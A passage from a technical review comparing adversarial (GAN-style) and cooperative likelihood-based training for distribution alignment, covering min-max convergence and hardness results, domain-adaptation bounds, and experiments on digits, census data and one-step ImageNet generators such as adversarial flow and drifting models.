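Another of their games has a good solution near (0.08, 0.4), which attracts any pair that starts close enough. But the solution is surrounded by a cycle that repels anything nearby, so training that starts further out is very unlikely to reach it. A local convergence proof would apply to this solution but be of little use. Averaging the path doesn't help, since the average can stop at a point that isn't a solution. The variants of Adam that they tried also failed on both games.

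Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether full-sized GANs fall into such cycles. Most of the networks Berard and colleagues examined had come close to a stationary point, so cycles are probably not the usual outcome.

### How long could it take?

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) compares how hard it is to solve minimisation and min-max problems. Finding a global solution is computationally intractable in general for both. A min-max problem may not even have one. For example, suppose one player chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. No pair is a solution, because the first player can gain by matching y whenever the numbers differ, and the second can gain by moving away whenever they are equal. Deciding whether a min-max problem has a solution is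 NP-hard in general.

They therefore use a weaker target, a point where neither player can improve the payoff by more than ε with a small move. Such a point always exists if the moves are small enough. For a single loss, gradient descent finds the equivalent point in a number of steps proportional to L/ε, regardless of the number of parameters. For a min-max problem, they prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that any algorithm that uses only the payoff's values and gradients can need exponentially many evaluations.

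An algorithm that can inspect the payoff's formula might do better, but they prove that the problem is PPAD-complete in that case. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and they include computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

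When two players lower the same loss, it falls with every move, so it measures their progress and they can never return to an earlier point. But if one player lowers the loss while the other raises it, the same values recur and the players can cycle.

The original proof did not cover GANs, because it used constraints that tie the two players' moves together, and nothing ties a generator's weights to a discriminator's. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed this gap by proving that the problem is just as hard when each parameter has its own range from 0 to 1. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when the constraints differ between the players, even a payoff as simple as xᵀAy is hard.

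These are worst-case results, and their proofs use elaborate payoffs that look nothing like a GAN's. They rule out a method that solves every smooth min-max problem quickly, but not one that works on the games people train. The worst-case guarantee for a single loss is more useful because it holds for every smooth loss.

### Can a score show that the distributions match?

Held-out AUB can rank models but cannot show that any of them has aligned the distributions, because its lowest possible value depends on the unknown entropies of the original data. In the shift example at θ = 2, with Q = N(1, 2), the AUB loss is 1.766 nats, and perfect alignment would lower it only to 1.419.

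Cho and colleagues compare AUB to the ELBO, the likelihood bound people use to rank VAEs. AUB can also be used to score invertible maps trained in another way, including adversarially, by freezing the maps, fitting a new Q to their output, and computing the loss on held-out data.

In translations between the digits 0, 1 and 2, AUB and FID ranked the three methods in the same order for each pair. The scores are not comparable across pairs, though. LRMF got its best AUB score on 1 and 2 but its best FID on 0 and 2.

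LRMF tries to supply the missing zero by estimating each domain's entropy with its own density model. But these estimates are cross-entropies, which overestimate entropy, so subtracting them can push the score below the true JSD. For example, N(0, 1) and an even mix of −1 and +1 both have mean 0 and variance 1. If all the density models are Gaussian, the LRMF score is therefore zero, even though the JSD is 0.693, the maximum.

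The loss from adversarial training is even less informative because it also depends on how well the discriminator has kept up with the map. Usman, Sud and colleagues give this as a reason for avoiding adversarial methods. A better test is to freeze the map, train a new discriminator from scratch and measure its loss on held-out data. But a new discriminator can also miss a difference, as one did with the census records, and neither family has a score that can guarantee the distributions match.

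### Matched distributions can be wrong

Suppose that training succeeds completely and the distributions match. Recall the two clinics, with heights averaging 67 inches in one and 170.18 centimetres in the other. If both distributions are Gaussian, multiplying by 2.54 aligns them. So does the map

T(h) = 170.18 − 2.54 (h − 67),

which turns the distribution back to front. A patient who is 71 inches tall comes out at 160 centimetres instead of 180. The JSD is zero for both maps. The AUB loss is also the same for both, since the Jacobian term uses the size of the slope and ignores its sign. More data or a better optimiser cannot help, because the wrong map is a perfect solution to the problem as stated.

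This is harmless in image generation, where it does not matter which noise produces which picture, but in domain adaptation the 4s in one collection of digit images can be matched to the 9s in the other.

Adaptation also fails, even without any swapping, when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have a disease and 40% at another. If the codes have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that sees only the codes must flag the same proportion of patients at each. If it flags 10%, it can be perfect at the first hospital, but at the second it misses sick patients who make up at least 30% of all patients there. If it flags 25%, it is wrong about at least 15% of patients at each hospital. Whatever proportion it flags, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 30 percentage points.

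Han Zhao and colleagues formalised this argument in 2019. It does not depend on how the match was achieved, so it applies equally to a discriminator and a density model. If the codes differ enough to let the classifier's flagging rates differ by up to 5 points, the errors need only add up to 25 points. Better alignment therefore makes the unavoidable error larger. The loss of accuracy in the census task comes from the same trade-off.

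Theory for domain adaptation puts the swapped classes and the unequal proportions into one term. Wang and Mao, in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, prove bounds of the form

error on new domain ≤ error on labelled domain + mismatch + λ*.

Here λ* is the lowest total error on the two domains that any single classifier in the chosen family could reach. Suppose 4s and 9s each make up 10% of the digits and alignment has swapped them. The classifier makes no errors on MNIST and the codes match, so the first two terms are zero. But any answer for a swapped code is wrong in one domain or the other, so λ* is 0.2, which is also the classifier's error rate on USPS.

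Measuring λ* requires labels from the new domain, which adaptation is meant to do without. Wang and Mao note that λ* can be very pessimistic and that other terms can replace it, but their alternative also depends on the new domain's true labels.

In these bounds too, a small mismatch can allow a lot of extra error. In the version that uses KL divergence, the mismatch term is at most √(2 KL), so a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats between the two sets of codes allows ten extra points of error. λ* also depends on the codes, so training the map can raise λ* while lowering the mismatch. The loss of either family would reflect only the lower mismatch.

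## Which did better when both were tried on the same task?

We can't tell from the theory which family aligns better in practice, so we have to rely on experiments. A fair experiment would use the same map, data and tuning effort for both methods, and judge them by a score that neither had trained on. Few experiments come close. Three papers that propose cooperative methods also test them against adversarial ones, and a team that wasn't proposing a cooperative method trained the same flow both ways.

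### Tabular data

Cho and colleagues reused the four tabular datasets from their comparison of cooperative methods for a comparison with adversarial training. They kept the same split of each dataset into two halves and used RealNVP flows for every method. The adversarial method was AlignFlow, trained either with discriminators alone or with the likelihood loss added. AlignFlow's discriminators are designed for images, so Cho and colleagues replaced them with a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 units.

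A GAN loss can't be compared with a likelihood, so every method was scored with the AUB loss on held-out records. For the adversarial maps, this meant first fitting a new Q to their output. The scores are in nats, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Columns | AlignFlow, discriminators only | AlignFlow, hybrid | AUB | AUB's lead over discriminators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINIBOONE | 42 | 18.18 | 19.49 | 12.11 | 6.07 |
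| GAS | 7 | −3.15 | −3.76 | −7.09 | 3.94 |
| HEPMASS | 20 | 21.70 | 21.42 | 18.26 | 3.44 |
| POWER | 5 | −0.39 | −0.43 | −1.19 | 0.80 |

AUB wins every row. AlignFlow trained on likelihood alone also beat both adversarial versions on all four datasets.

Most of this lead must come from how well Q fits the output, though, rather than from better alignment. The AUB loss is the sum of the JSD between the mapped domains, the misfit KL(M, Q) between the pooled output and Q, and the average entropy of the original data. The entropy is the same for every method on a given dataset. The JSD lies between 0 and 0.693, so even if AUB had aligned the halves of MINIBOONE perfectly and the discriminators hadn't aligned them at all, the JSD would explain only 0.693 of the 6.07 nats. The fit of Q must account for at least the other 5.38. The same calculation gives at least 3.25 nats for GAS and 2.75 for HEPMASS.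 Only on POWER could alignment explain most of the lead.

Q can fit the mapped data poorly even when the domains match. Suppose both domains are the same equal mixture of N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1). Leaving them unchanged matches them perfectly, but if Q is a single Gaussian, the loss is still 0.94 nats above its minimum. AUB trains its maps to produce output that Q can fit, while training against a discriminator does not.

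Cho and colleagues chose this score because, they say, no natural metric exists for GAN-based alignment of tabular data. Training a new classifier to tell the mapped halves apart would have been a useful check. They did evaluate the adversarial versions of AlignFlow with an outside score, classification accuracy, in another experiment on USPS digits. Their FID tests on digit translation included only the likelihood version.

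In the plotted training curves, adversarial AlignFlow's discriminator loss and validation metric both oscillate, while AUB's training and validation losses fall smoothly. A discriminator's loss would not fall steadily even in a successful run, so the validation curve is the better evidence that the adversarial training was unstable.

### One flow trained both ways

Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) offer the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of training in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*. They trained the same RealNVP architecture to generate images, once by maximum likelihood and once as a Wasserstein GAN, using MNIST digits and 32 × 32 pixel celebrity faces from CelebA. Maximum likelihood here is the AUB loss with a single map and Q fixed as a standard Gaussian, so the comparison tests AlignFlow's kind of cooperative training rather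 than a learnable Q.

The adversarial generators produced better faces, and the difference was largest for the shallowest flow. With likelihood training, that flow produced patches that looked right locally but did not form a coherent face.

The densities gave the opposite result, with likelihood training ahead. Because a flow can calculate the density of any image, Danihelka and colleagues could measure how many bits each model needs per pixel value to encode real faces that it had not trained on. A model that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely needs 8. The deepest flow needed 4.27 bits after likelihood training, while the flows needed more than 8 after adversarial training. All 19,867 validation images had a low density under the adversarially trained flows, so a few outliers don't explain the result.

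The adversarial flow gave its own samples a very high density, with a negative log-density of −1.12 bits per value. (This is negative because a density can exceed one.) Danihelka and colleagues conclude that the generator puts almost all of its probability into a region with nearly zero volume. Real faces lie outside this region. The researchers had similar trouble with the original JSD-based GAN loss.

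Running each flow backwards on real faces also tests how well it matches their distribution. If a flow turns Gaussian noise exactly into the distribution of faces, running it backwards on real faces must give Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the first two noise variables, the standard deviations were 1.06 and 1.03 after likelihood training, and 3.95 and 8.96 after adversarial training. The second variable also had a mean of 1.62 in the adversarial flow. If its values were roughly Gaussian, about three quarters of real faces would correspond to a value beyond ±3, which noise produces only 0.3% of the time. The adversarial flow would almost never generate those faces.

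The likelihood-trained flow came closer to the true distribution, but the adversarial one produced more convincing pictures, so which did better depends on the task. A person judging faces will prefer the adversarial one, but somebody who needs the mapping to preserve every kind of record should prefer the likelihood-trained flow.

The adversarially trained flows used weight clipping. Danihelka and colleagues say that WGAN-GP would have given better samples but that their other conclusions are similar with it. They also found signs that the critic limited how well the generator did. They trained a separate critic, used only for evaluation, to estimate the Wasserstein distance between generated and real faces. Among the flows trained by likelihood, the deepest came closest to the real faces. Among those trained adversarially, flows with 7 and 19 coupling layers did about equally well, and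 both had trained against the same type of critic.

### Translating USPS digits into MNIST

Cho and colleagues also tested whether alignment helps a classifier. They compressed MNIST and USPS images to 32 numbers each with a VAE trained on both collections without labels. They then trained flows to translate between the two sets of codes and counted how many translated digits a classifier recognised. All the methods had about the same number of parameters.

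The hybrid version of AlignFlow has a weight that sets how much the likelihood loss counts beside the discriminators, and they tried four values:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlignFlow, discriminators only | 11.1% |
| AlignFlow, likelihood weight 0.01 | 16.6% |
| AlignFlow, likelihood weight 0.1 | 63.8% |
| AlignFlow, likelihood weight 1 | 68.6% |
| AlignFlow, likelihood weight 10 | 35.7% |
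| AlignFlow, likelihood only | 22.0% |
| LRMF | 12.7% |
| AUB | 77.5% |

Guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so training with the discriminators alone did no better than chance. The sample images show mode collapse in that run and in the one with a weight of 0.01. But the best hybrid did far better than likelihood alone, so the discriminators helped once the likelihood term kept the maps from collapsing.

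AUB beat the best hybrid by nine points of accuracy, with no weight to tune. That is the paper's strongest result for cooperative training, since AUB does not optimise accuracy directly. More tuning of the hybrid could shrink the lead, because the weights tried were a factor of ten apart and accuracy fell steeply between 1 and 10. AlignFlow's results also seem to depend a lot on who runs it. Grover and colleagues, who designed it, usually got their worst results from likelihood alone, while Cho and colleagues found that the discriminators alone did worse than likelihood alone.

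The table also lacks a row for a classifier with no adaptation. Its caption gives the direction as USPS to MNIST, and the sample images show USPS digits translated into the style of MNIST, which suggests that the classifier was trained on MNIST labels. Such classifiers usually get 75–82% of USPS digits right without adaptation, so 77.5% may be little or no improvement, although Cho and colleagues' classifier worked from compressed codes and could have started lower.

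### Replacing the discriminator in DANN

DANN trains its encoder against a domain discriminator by adding a layer that reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient before it reaches the encoder. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2017) points out that this is the true min-max game, which has the usual problem that its gradient vanishes early in training.

Gong, Usman and colleagues kept DANN's encoder and classifier and replaced the discriminator's loss with the plug-in version of VAUB. This is a good design because only the alignment loss changes. They trained the classifier with MNIST labels and tested it on MNIST-M. Averaged over five random seeds, accuracy was 75.42% for DANN, 75.53% for VAUB and 76.47% for VAUB with added noise.

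The first two figures differ by about one image in 900. The paper does not give the spread between seeds, but the 2017 paper lists a spread of 1.8 points for the same gradient-reversal method on another digit task. If the runs here varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. That is larger than the noisy version's lead, so the three methods are best treated as tied.

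All three methods did adapt. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists accuracies of 57–64% for classifiers that go from MNIST to MNIST-M without adaptation. It also lists 97.5% for Co-DA, an adversarial method whose developers tuned its settings on some labelled target images. Gong, Usman and colleagues say they tuned DANN as well as they could and deliberately left out state-of-the-art methods. Their result therefore shows that a cooperative loss can replace the discriminator of a basic adversarial method without losing accuracy on this task.

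They also count it as an advantage that the VAUB loss fell together with the test error during training, while DANN's adversarial loss gave no useful sign of how well the classifier was doing. Someone adapting a classifier to unlabelled data needs such a sign to know when to stop training. However, any two quantities that both improve over a run will correlate across its epochs. The plots don't test whether the VAUB loss can help choose between different settings, which is harder.

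### MNIST and USPS with a learned score

SAUB has the most favourable published results for a cooperative method on digits. The adversarial method to beat is ADDA, from the same 2017 paper. Its training goes in stages:

1. Train an encoder and a classifier on the labelled dataset, then freeze both.
2. Copy the encoder's weights into a second encoder for the unlabelled dataset.
3. Train a discriminator to tell the two sets of codes apart, and train the second encoder against it with the non-saturating loss.
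4. Read the unlabelled digits with the second encoder and the original classifier.

Freezing the first encoder gives the second a fixed target, as in image generation. According to the paper, the GAN loss leads to oscillation if both distributions are changing, because the discriminator can flip its prediction once the codes match.

The table below adds results for two other adversarial methods to those of Gong, Lim and Inouye. The results for CoGAN, which trains a pair of linked image generators, come from the ADDA paper, and those for M-ADDA, a later variant of ADDA, come from the survey. An arrow points from the labelled dataset to the unlabelled one.

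| Method | Type | MNIST → USPS | USPS → MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | adversarial | 77.1% | 73.0% |
| ADDA | adversarial | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| CoGAN | adversarial | 91.2% | 89.1% |
| M-ADDA | adversarial | 98% | 97% |
| VAUB | cooperative | 40.7% | 45.3% |
| SAUB | cooperative | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| SAUB with pixel distances | cooperative | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| SAUB with CLIP distances | cooperative | 96.1% | 97.4% |

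Plain SAUB is 1.3 points behind ADDA in one direction and 4.6 points behind in the other. It beats ADDA only with the geometry term, which penalizes changes in the distances between images.

That comparison also probably favours SAUB. Gong, Lim and Inouye write that all the methods use the same encoder and classifier architecture. But their four figures for DANN and ADDA match those in the 2017 paper to the decimal, and that paper used a small, older network called LeNet. New runs would be unlikely to reproduce all four figures exactly, so they were probably copied. This is common practice. *Semi-Supervised Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2021) states that its baselines come from earlier publications, and *E-ADDA* (2022) lists the same 77.1% and 89.4%.

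Whether the baselines were copied matters because the 2017 experiments used much less data. They sampled 2,000 images from MNIST and 1,800 from USPS, whereas Gong, Lim and Inouye describe the task with all 70,000 and 9,298. If the baselines were copied, the adversarial methods had about a thirty-fifth of the MNIST images and a fifth of the USPS images, and ADDA still did better than plain SAUB.

The geometry term adds information that ADDA and DANN did not have. Pixel distances add a modest amount, because two images of the same digit tend to have more similar pixels than images of different digits. Gong, Lim and Inouye measured how well the distance between two images predicts whether they belong to the same class, and CLIP's distances did this better than pixel distances on both MNIST and USPS. Preserving CLIP's distances therefore gives the encoder substantial information about which digits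 belong together, and matching the distributions cannot provide this. The same penalty could be added to ADDA, but Gong, Lim and Inouye did not try this, so their table does not separate the benefit of CLIP from the benefit of cooperative training.

Later adversarial methods reached similar scores without CLIP. M-ADDA is in the table, and *E-ADDA* reports 95.4% from MNIST to USPS. The 2021 variant reports 98.1% and 97.8% in the two directions, but it is described as semi-supervised in its title, so it may have used some labels that the others lacked. The survey also lists 98.2% and 99.5% for a method by French and colleagues that it does not mark as adversarial. These figures come from different networks and different amounts of data, so small gaps between them don't reliably show which method is better.

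The differences within each family are larger than the difference between the families. Among the adversarial methods, ADDA beats DANN by 12 points from MNIST to USPS. SAUB beats VAUB by 47 points, though both minimise a bound of the same form. ADDA and SAUB are about one point apart. For these digits, the choice of target, density model and network seems to matter more than whether the loss is shared or adversarial.

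### Is ADDA hard to tune?

Published scores are usually the best achieved, so they don't show how often a method fails. ADDA's reliability is mixed. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) independently re-implemented it for all six pairings of MNIST, USPS and SVHN. ADDA improved accuracy on the unlabelled dataset in five of them, and by a significant amount in four.

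In Usman, Saenko and Kulis's sweep, only 6.9% of the ADDA runs from SVHN to MNIST beat a classifier with no adaptation. The 2017 ADDA paper, however, reports that the method raises accuracy on the same task from 60.1% to 76.0%. Both results can be true if ADDA has good settings that are hard to find. For a practitioner without labels to tune on, the proportion of runs that succeed may matter more than the best score.

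Some adversarial methods fail entirely on harder tasks. "Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation" (2017) reports that CoGAN performed about as well as ADDA between MNIST and USPS but did not converge between SVHN and MNIST. It suggests that SVHN and MNIST are too different for CoGAN's coupled generators.

Cooperative training also needs tuning. Gong, Lim and Inouye had to search for a good scale for SAUB's initial weights. Nobody has yet run a sweep like the one for ADDA to measure how often SAUB or VAUB fails over a wide range of settings.

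### Fair income predictions

The last task is fair income prediction on the Adult census data. LAFTR trains an encoder and an income classifier against a discriminator trained to recover gender. Gong, Usman and colleagues replaced the discriminator with VAUB and kept LAFTR's encoder and classifier design.

They report the classifier's accuracy and its demographic parity gap, the difference between the proportions of men and women it predicts to earn more than $50,000. Each method has a weight that trades accuracy for fairness.

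| Method and fairness weight | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| VAUB, 100 | 74.0% | 0 |
| VAUB, 50 | 76.0% | 0.02 points |
| VAUB, 10 | 79.7% | 5.8 points |
| VAUB, 1 | 83.5% | 25.2 points |
| LAFTR, 1,000 | 76.5% | 1.5 points |
| LAFTR, 4 | 77.0% | 2.2 points |
| LAFTR, 0.1 | 83.8% | 21.0 points |

Gong, Usman and colleagues stress that VAUB can bring the gap to zero with only a small loss of accuracy, and that LAFTR did not reach zero even with a very large weight. But about three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a rule that predicts "no" for everybody is right about 75% of the time and has a gap of exactly zero. VAUB's fairest setting does slightly worse than this rule, and its next fairest does about a point better. LAFTR's two fairest settings are also within a couple of points of it, so none of these four classifiers has learned much useful information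 about income.

The comparison is more useful where the classifiers do predict something. No LAFTR setting has the same gap as a VAUB setting, but choosing at random between two classifiers for each person gives an accuracy and gap between theirs, so the methods can still be compared at the same gap. Mixing the classifiers in LAFTR's last two rows to get a gap of 5.8 points gives an accuracy of 78.3%, against VAUB's 79.7%. Mixing those in VAUB's last two rows to get a gap of 21 points gives 82.7%, against LAFTR's 83.8%. VAUB is therefore about a point ahead when the gap is small, and LAFTR about a point ahead when it is large. Neither lead is convincing, because there is only one figure per setting and no spread between runs.

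The gap also applies only to the classifier trained with the encoder. Another classifier might still detect gender in the same codes, as happened with the two adversarial methods that Gupta and colleagues re-examined and with an encoder trained on the VAUB loss alone.

Gong, Lim and Inouye later repeated the comparison with SAUB, using codes of eight numbers. They plotted accuracy against the parity gap for SAUB, LAFTR, VAUB and two other non-adversarial methods, and report that SAUB was the most accurate at the same gap. SAUB again had the geometry term, this time using ordinary distances between records because CLIP cannot process a census table. This term uses no outside knowledge, but it gives SAUB a second way to preserve information, which LAFTR did not have. The plot is therefore evidence for the cooperative loss and the geometry term together, not for the loss alone.

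### Small tests by interested researchers

Ziyu Gong and David Inouye co-authored all three papers that compare a learnable Q or score with adversarial training. Each paper introduces a cooperative method and compares it with adversarial baselines that the same researchers ran or chose. Ben Usman, who worked on the dual objective and on LRMF, also co-authored the VAUB paper. People tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the papers report some that don't favour their methods, such as plain SAUB doing worse than ADDA. Danihelka and colleagues had no stake in a cooperative method, and their result was the most evenly divided.

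The tasks are also small. The images are digits of 28 × 28 pixels or less, apart from the 32 × 32 faces in the 2017 flow experiment. The tables have between 5 and 114 input columns, and the flows for the tabular tests have at most a few million parameters. Gong, Usman and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are deliberately simple and may not carry over to realistic problems.

The adversarial baselines are also old, dating from 2016 (DANN), 2017 (ADDA), 2018 (LAFTR) and 2019 (AlignFlow). R3GAN's more stable training loss came later, and no one has yet compared it with a cooperative loss on the same maps and data.

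## Where are adversaries still used, and what has replaced them?

Image generation allows a larger and more recent comparison than the digit and census tests. The usual benchmark is one-step generation on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, where a network turns random noise and one of 1,000 class labels into a photograph of that class in a single pass. Diffusion and flow models usually take dozens or hundreds of passes, while GANs have always taken one, so an adversary should be very useful here.

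Adversarial methods no longer hold the best scores. In *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action*, Liang, Huang and Ling (2026) list an FID (lower is better) of 2.30 for StyleGAN-XL, the best GAN in their comparison. Their own method, which has no discriminator, scores 1.05.

### Adversarial flow models

A GAN loss constrains the distribution of the generator's output but not which noise produces which picture. If the noise z follows N(0, 1) and the data follow N(2, 1), both G(z) = z + 2 and G(z) = 2 − z are perfect generators. For images there are infinitely many perfect maps, and Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Flow Models* that GANs are hard to train partly because the generator keeps drifting among them.

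They keep the discriminator and add a term to the generator's loss:

λ × the average of ‖G(z) − z‖² / n,

where n is the number of values in an image. The noise must have the same size as the image. In the example, the average squared distance is 4 for z + 2 and 8 for 2 − z, so the term favours the first map. For Gaussian noise and squared distance, a theorem by Brenier guarantees that exactly one map is cheapest.

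The new term also pulls the generator towards copying its noise. If the generator adds θ to the noise, and the critic is linear with an R1 penalty of weight 1, the equilibrium is θ = 2/(1 + 2λ) instead of 2. That is 1.43 for λ = 0.2 and 1.96 for λ = 0.01. Lin and colleagues therefore start at 0.2 and lower λ during training. After 100 epochs, their smallest model (B/2, 130 million parameters) had an FID of 8.51 when λ was lowered to 0.01 and 29.4 when it was kept at 0.2.

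Without the term, Lin and colleagues found that training diverged at all three gradient penalty strengths they tried, with an FID above 170 after 20 epochs. The best setting with the term reached an FID of 54. R3GAN trained stably with the same paired loss and two penalties, but it used a convolutional network, whereas Lin and colleagues used a standard transformer.

The ablation shows that the term stabilises training but not why. In the game θψ from the shift example, the term is λθ², which damps the circling directly. With λ = 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 0.985 instead of 1.005. So the benefit could come from this damping as well as from fixing the map. Lin and colleagues do have some evidence for their explanation, since on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians their method learned the same map from different random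 starting weights, while ordinary GANs learned different ones.

The largest standard model (XL/2, 673 million parameters) has an FID of 2.38. This rises to 3.98 without augmentation of the discriminator's inputs or help from a separately trained classifier, which pushes the generator towards images of the requested class. Deeper generators, made by running the same 28 layers two or four times within one pass, score 2.08 with 56 layers and 1.94 with 112. The 28-layer model scores 2.11 in two steps and 2.02 in four, using the same computation as the deeper versions, so the extra depth gains very little over extra steps.

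The method needs 1.88 times the training computation of AlphaFlow, a one-step method without a discriminator. Fixing the map also does not prevent vanishing gradients, so Lin and colleagues still rely on gradient penalties, augmentation and occasional discriminator resets.

### Discriminators for finishing a trained model

*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, from the same group, uses a discriminator to improve a model that already works. Flow matching trains a network with a squared-error loss to predict the velocity that carries a noisy image towards the data. A network of limited size always makes some errors, and the loss penalises an error that leads to an unnatural image no more than a harmless one of the same size.

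The new method replaces the squared error with a discriminator that assigns a score to every noisy image. For each velocity, it measures how fast the score rises in that direction. The discriminator is trained to make this rate +1 for true velocities and −1 for those the network predicts, while the network is trained to bring the rate for its predictions to +1.

After SiT, a flow model, had trained for 1,400 epochs, ten more epochs with the discriminator lowered its FID from 8.26 to 3.63, while ten more epochs of flow matching instead raised it to 8.64. For JiT, a model that works directly on pixels, FID fell from 7.17 to 3.57 with the discriminator and rose to 9.30 without it, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

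These figures are for generation without guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the effect of the class label. With the best guidance for each version, the improvement is smaller. SiT's FID falls from 2.06 to 1.53, and JiT's from 1.86 to 1.80. At the strongest guidance reported for SiT, the original model is slightly better, with an FID of 2.25 against 2.37. Guidance and the discriminator seem to correct some of the same errors. The method leaves the number of passes unchanged, so it is not an alternative to one-step generators.

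Discriminators are also common in distillation, which compresses a many-step model into one that takes one or a few steps. Most such methods combine several losses, but *ROAD* (2026) uses a GAN loss alone to turn text-to-image models into one-step generators. Its FID of 11.03 was better than that of every baseline it was compared with. Scores for text-to-image models are on different data and are not comparable with the ImageNet ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the one-step version had a better FID than rival four-step methods, but slightly lower scores for human preference.

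In both uses, the generator starts from a network that already makes good images. This may make adversarial training easier than it is from a random start, because the convergence proofs for GANs with gradient penalties apply only near an equilibrium.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A Wasserstein critic must learn which function with a slope of at most 1 best separates real from generated data. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a different set of functions, for which the maximisation has a closed-form solution.

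The set comes from a kernel k(x, y), a fixed formula for how similar two points are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2s²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards zero over a distance of a few times s. Up to a constant factor, the best critic scores a point by its average similarity to the real data minus its average similarity to the generated data. Substituting this critic gives

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

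where x and x′ are independent real samples and y and y′ are independent generated ones. All three averages can be estimated from a batch. The generator lowers one number, with no second network to train.

With MMD, the choice of kernel replaces the discriminator. In the shift example at θ = 10, MMD² has a slope of only 0.0000002 with a narrow kernel (s = 1), because no real point is similar to any generated one. With a wide kernel (s = 10), the slope is 0.12. But at θ = 0.1 the slope is 0.002 with the wide kernel and 0.038 with the narrow one, so the wide kernel is worse at correcting small errors. Adding noise to the data involves the same trade-off.

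For images, the similarity of raw pixels is a poor guide. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, trained a classical MMD generator in their ImageNet set-up and got an FID of 214.6, meaning its images were not recognisable. Computing similarities between the features of a pretrained image encoder lowered this to 18.61. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) fine-tunes a one-step generator with an MMD over ten pretrained encoders. The generator scores 1.30 on a metric that uses a different distance and fourteen encoders, compared with about 2.05 for the best earlier generator and 1 for real photographs.

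MMD and the drifting method avoid the adversarial game, but they differ from the cooperative methods that share a loss with a density model Q. They have no Q and give no upper bound on the JSD, and the generator does not have to be invertible or have a decoder.

### One drifting update

Deng and colleagues' method moves generated samples directly. For a generated sample x, the drift is

V(x) = (weighted average of real samples) − (weighted average of generated samples).

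A sample y has the weight exp(−‖x − y‖/τ), rescaled so that the weights in each average add up to one. The nearest samples therefore count most, and τ sets how quickly the influence fades. Real samples attract x and generated samples repel it. A training step works as follows:

1. Choose some classes. For each one, generate a batch of images from noise and draw a batch of real images, for example 64 of each.
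2. Run all the images through a frozen encoder to get their features.
3. Compute V for the features of each generated image.
4. Add V to those features to get a target, and treat the target as a constant.
5. Move the generator's parameters one step to reduce the squared distance between its output features and the target.

The next step starts again with new samples and new targets.

Suppose the real points are 0 and 4, the generated points are 0 and 1, and τ = 2. For the generated point at 1, the weighted average of the real points is 1.08 and that of the generated points is 0.62, so its target is 1.45. The point at 0 gets a target of 0.10. If the generator hits every target exactly, the two points are within 0.04 of 0 and 4 after eight updates. In the GAN examples, the discriminator could leave both generated points on the same real point, but here repulsion keeps them apart and the uncovered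 real point pulls one of them toward it.

The pull weakens quickly with distance, so drifting has a problem similar to the vanishing gradient. If the second real point were at 40 instead of 4, it would add only 0.0000002 to the real average for the point at 1.

When the two distributions match, the two averages are equal and V is zero everywhere. Sample quality depends on this balance. In a test with a B/2 generator, FID was 8.46 with the standard rule, 41 when attraction was 1.5 times as strong, and 177 with no repulsion.

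The method trains the generator without an adversary, but it lacks the descent guarantee of a single fixed loss. Its targets move whenever the generator does, and Liang and colleagues note that a drift field is not always the gradient of an energy. Deng and colleagues point out that zero drift does not generally imply that the distributions match, although they prove that it does in special cases. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Drifting Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, interpret the drift as the gradient that an optimal discriminator would supply. On that view, the kernel formula replaces a trained discriminator.

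### What drifting costs

The best drifting model in the compressed image space that most of these generators use has an FID of 1.54, and a version that outputs pixels directly has 1.61. The pixel version uses 87 billion operations per image, compared with 1,574 billion for StyleGAN-XL. Training is slow because each step computes the distances between many generated and real images, and the best models trained for 1,280 epochs. Liang and colleagues report 36.8 seconds per step for the larger model (L/2) with a batch of 8,192, so 1,280 epochs would take about 85 days on their hardware.

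Several groups have tried to reduce the computation this takes. *DriftXpress* (Falahati, Creager and colleagues, 2026) uses precomputed summaries of the training data in place of most comparisons with real images. On ImageNet this was 2.64 times as fast, with an FID of 9.21 against 8.83. *Refresh or Realize?* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) found that, for the same training time, using extra computation to compute new targets gave a lower FID than using it to fit each target more closely. The drift estimated from one batch is noisy, and drawing a new batch changes its direction much more than a parameter update does.

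Liang and colleagues choose targets that the generator can reach with a small change to its parameters. Their L/2 model scored 1.32 after 384 epochs with a batch size of 2,048. At their reported speeds, this training takes about 28 days, a third of the time needed for the drifting model that scored 1.54.

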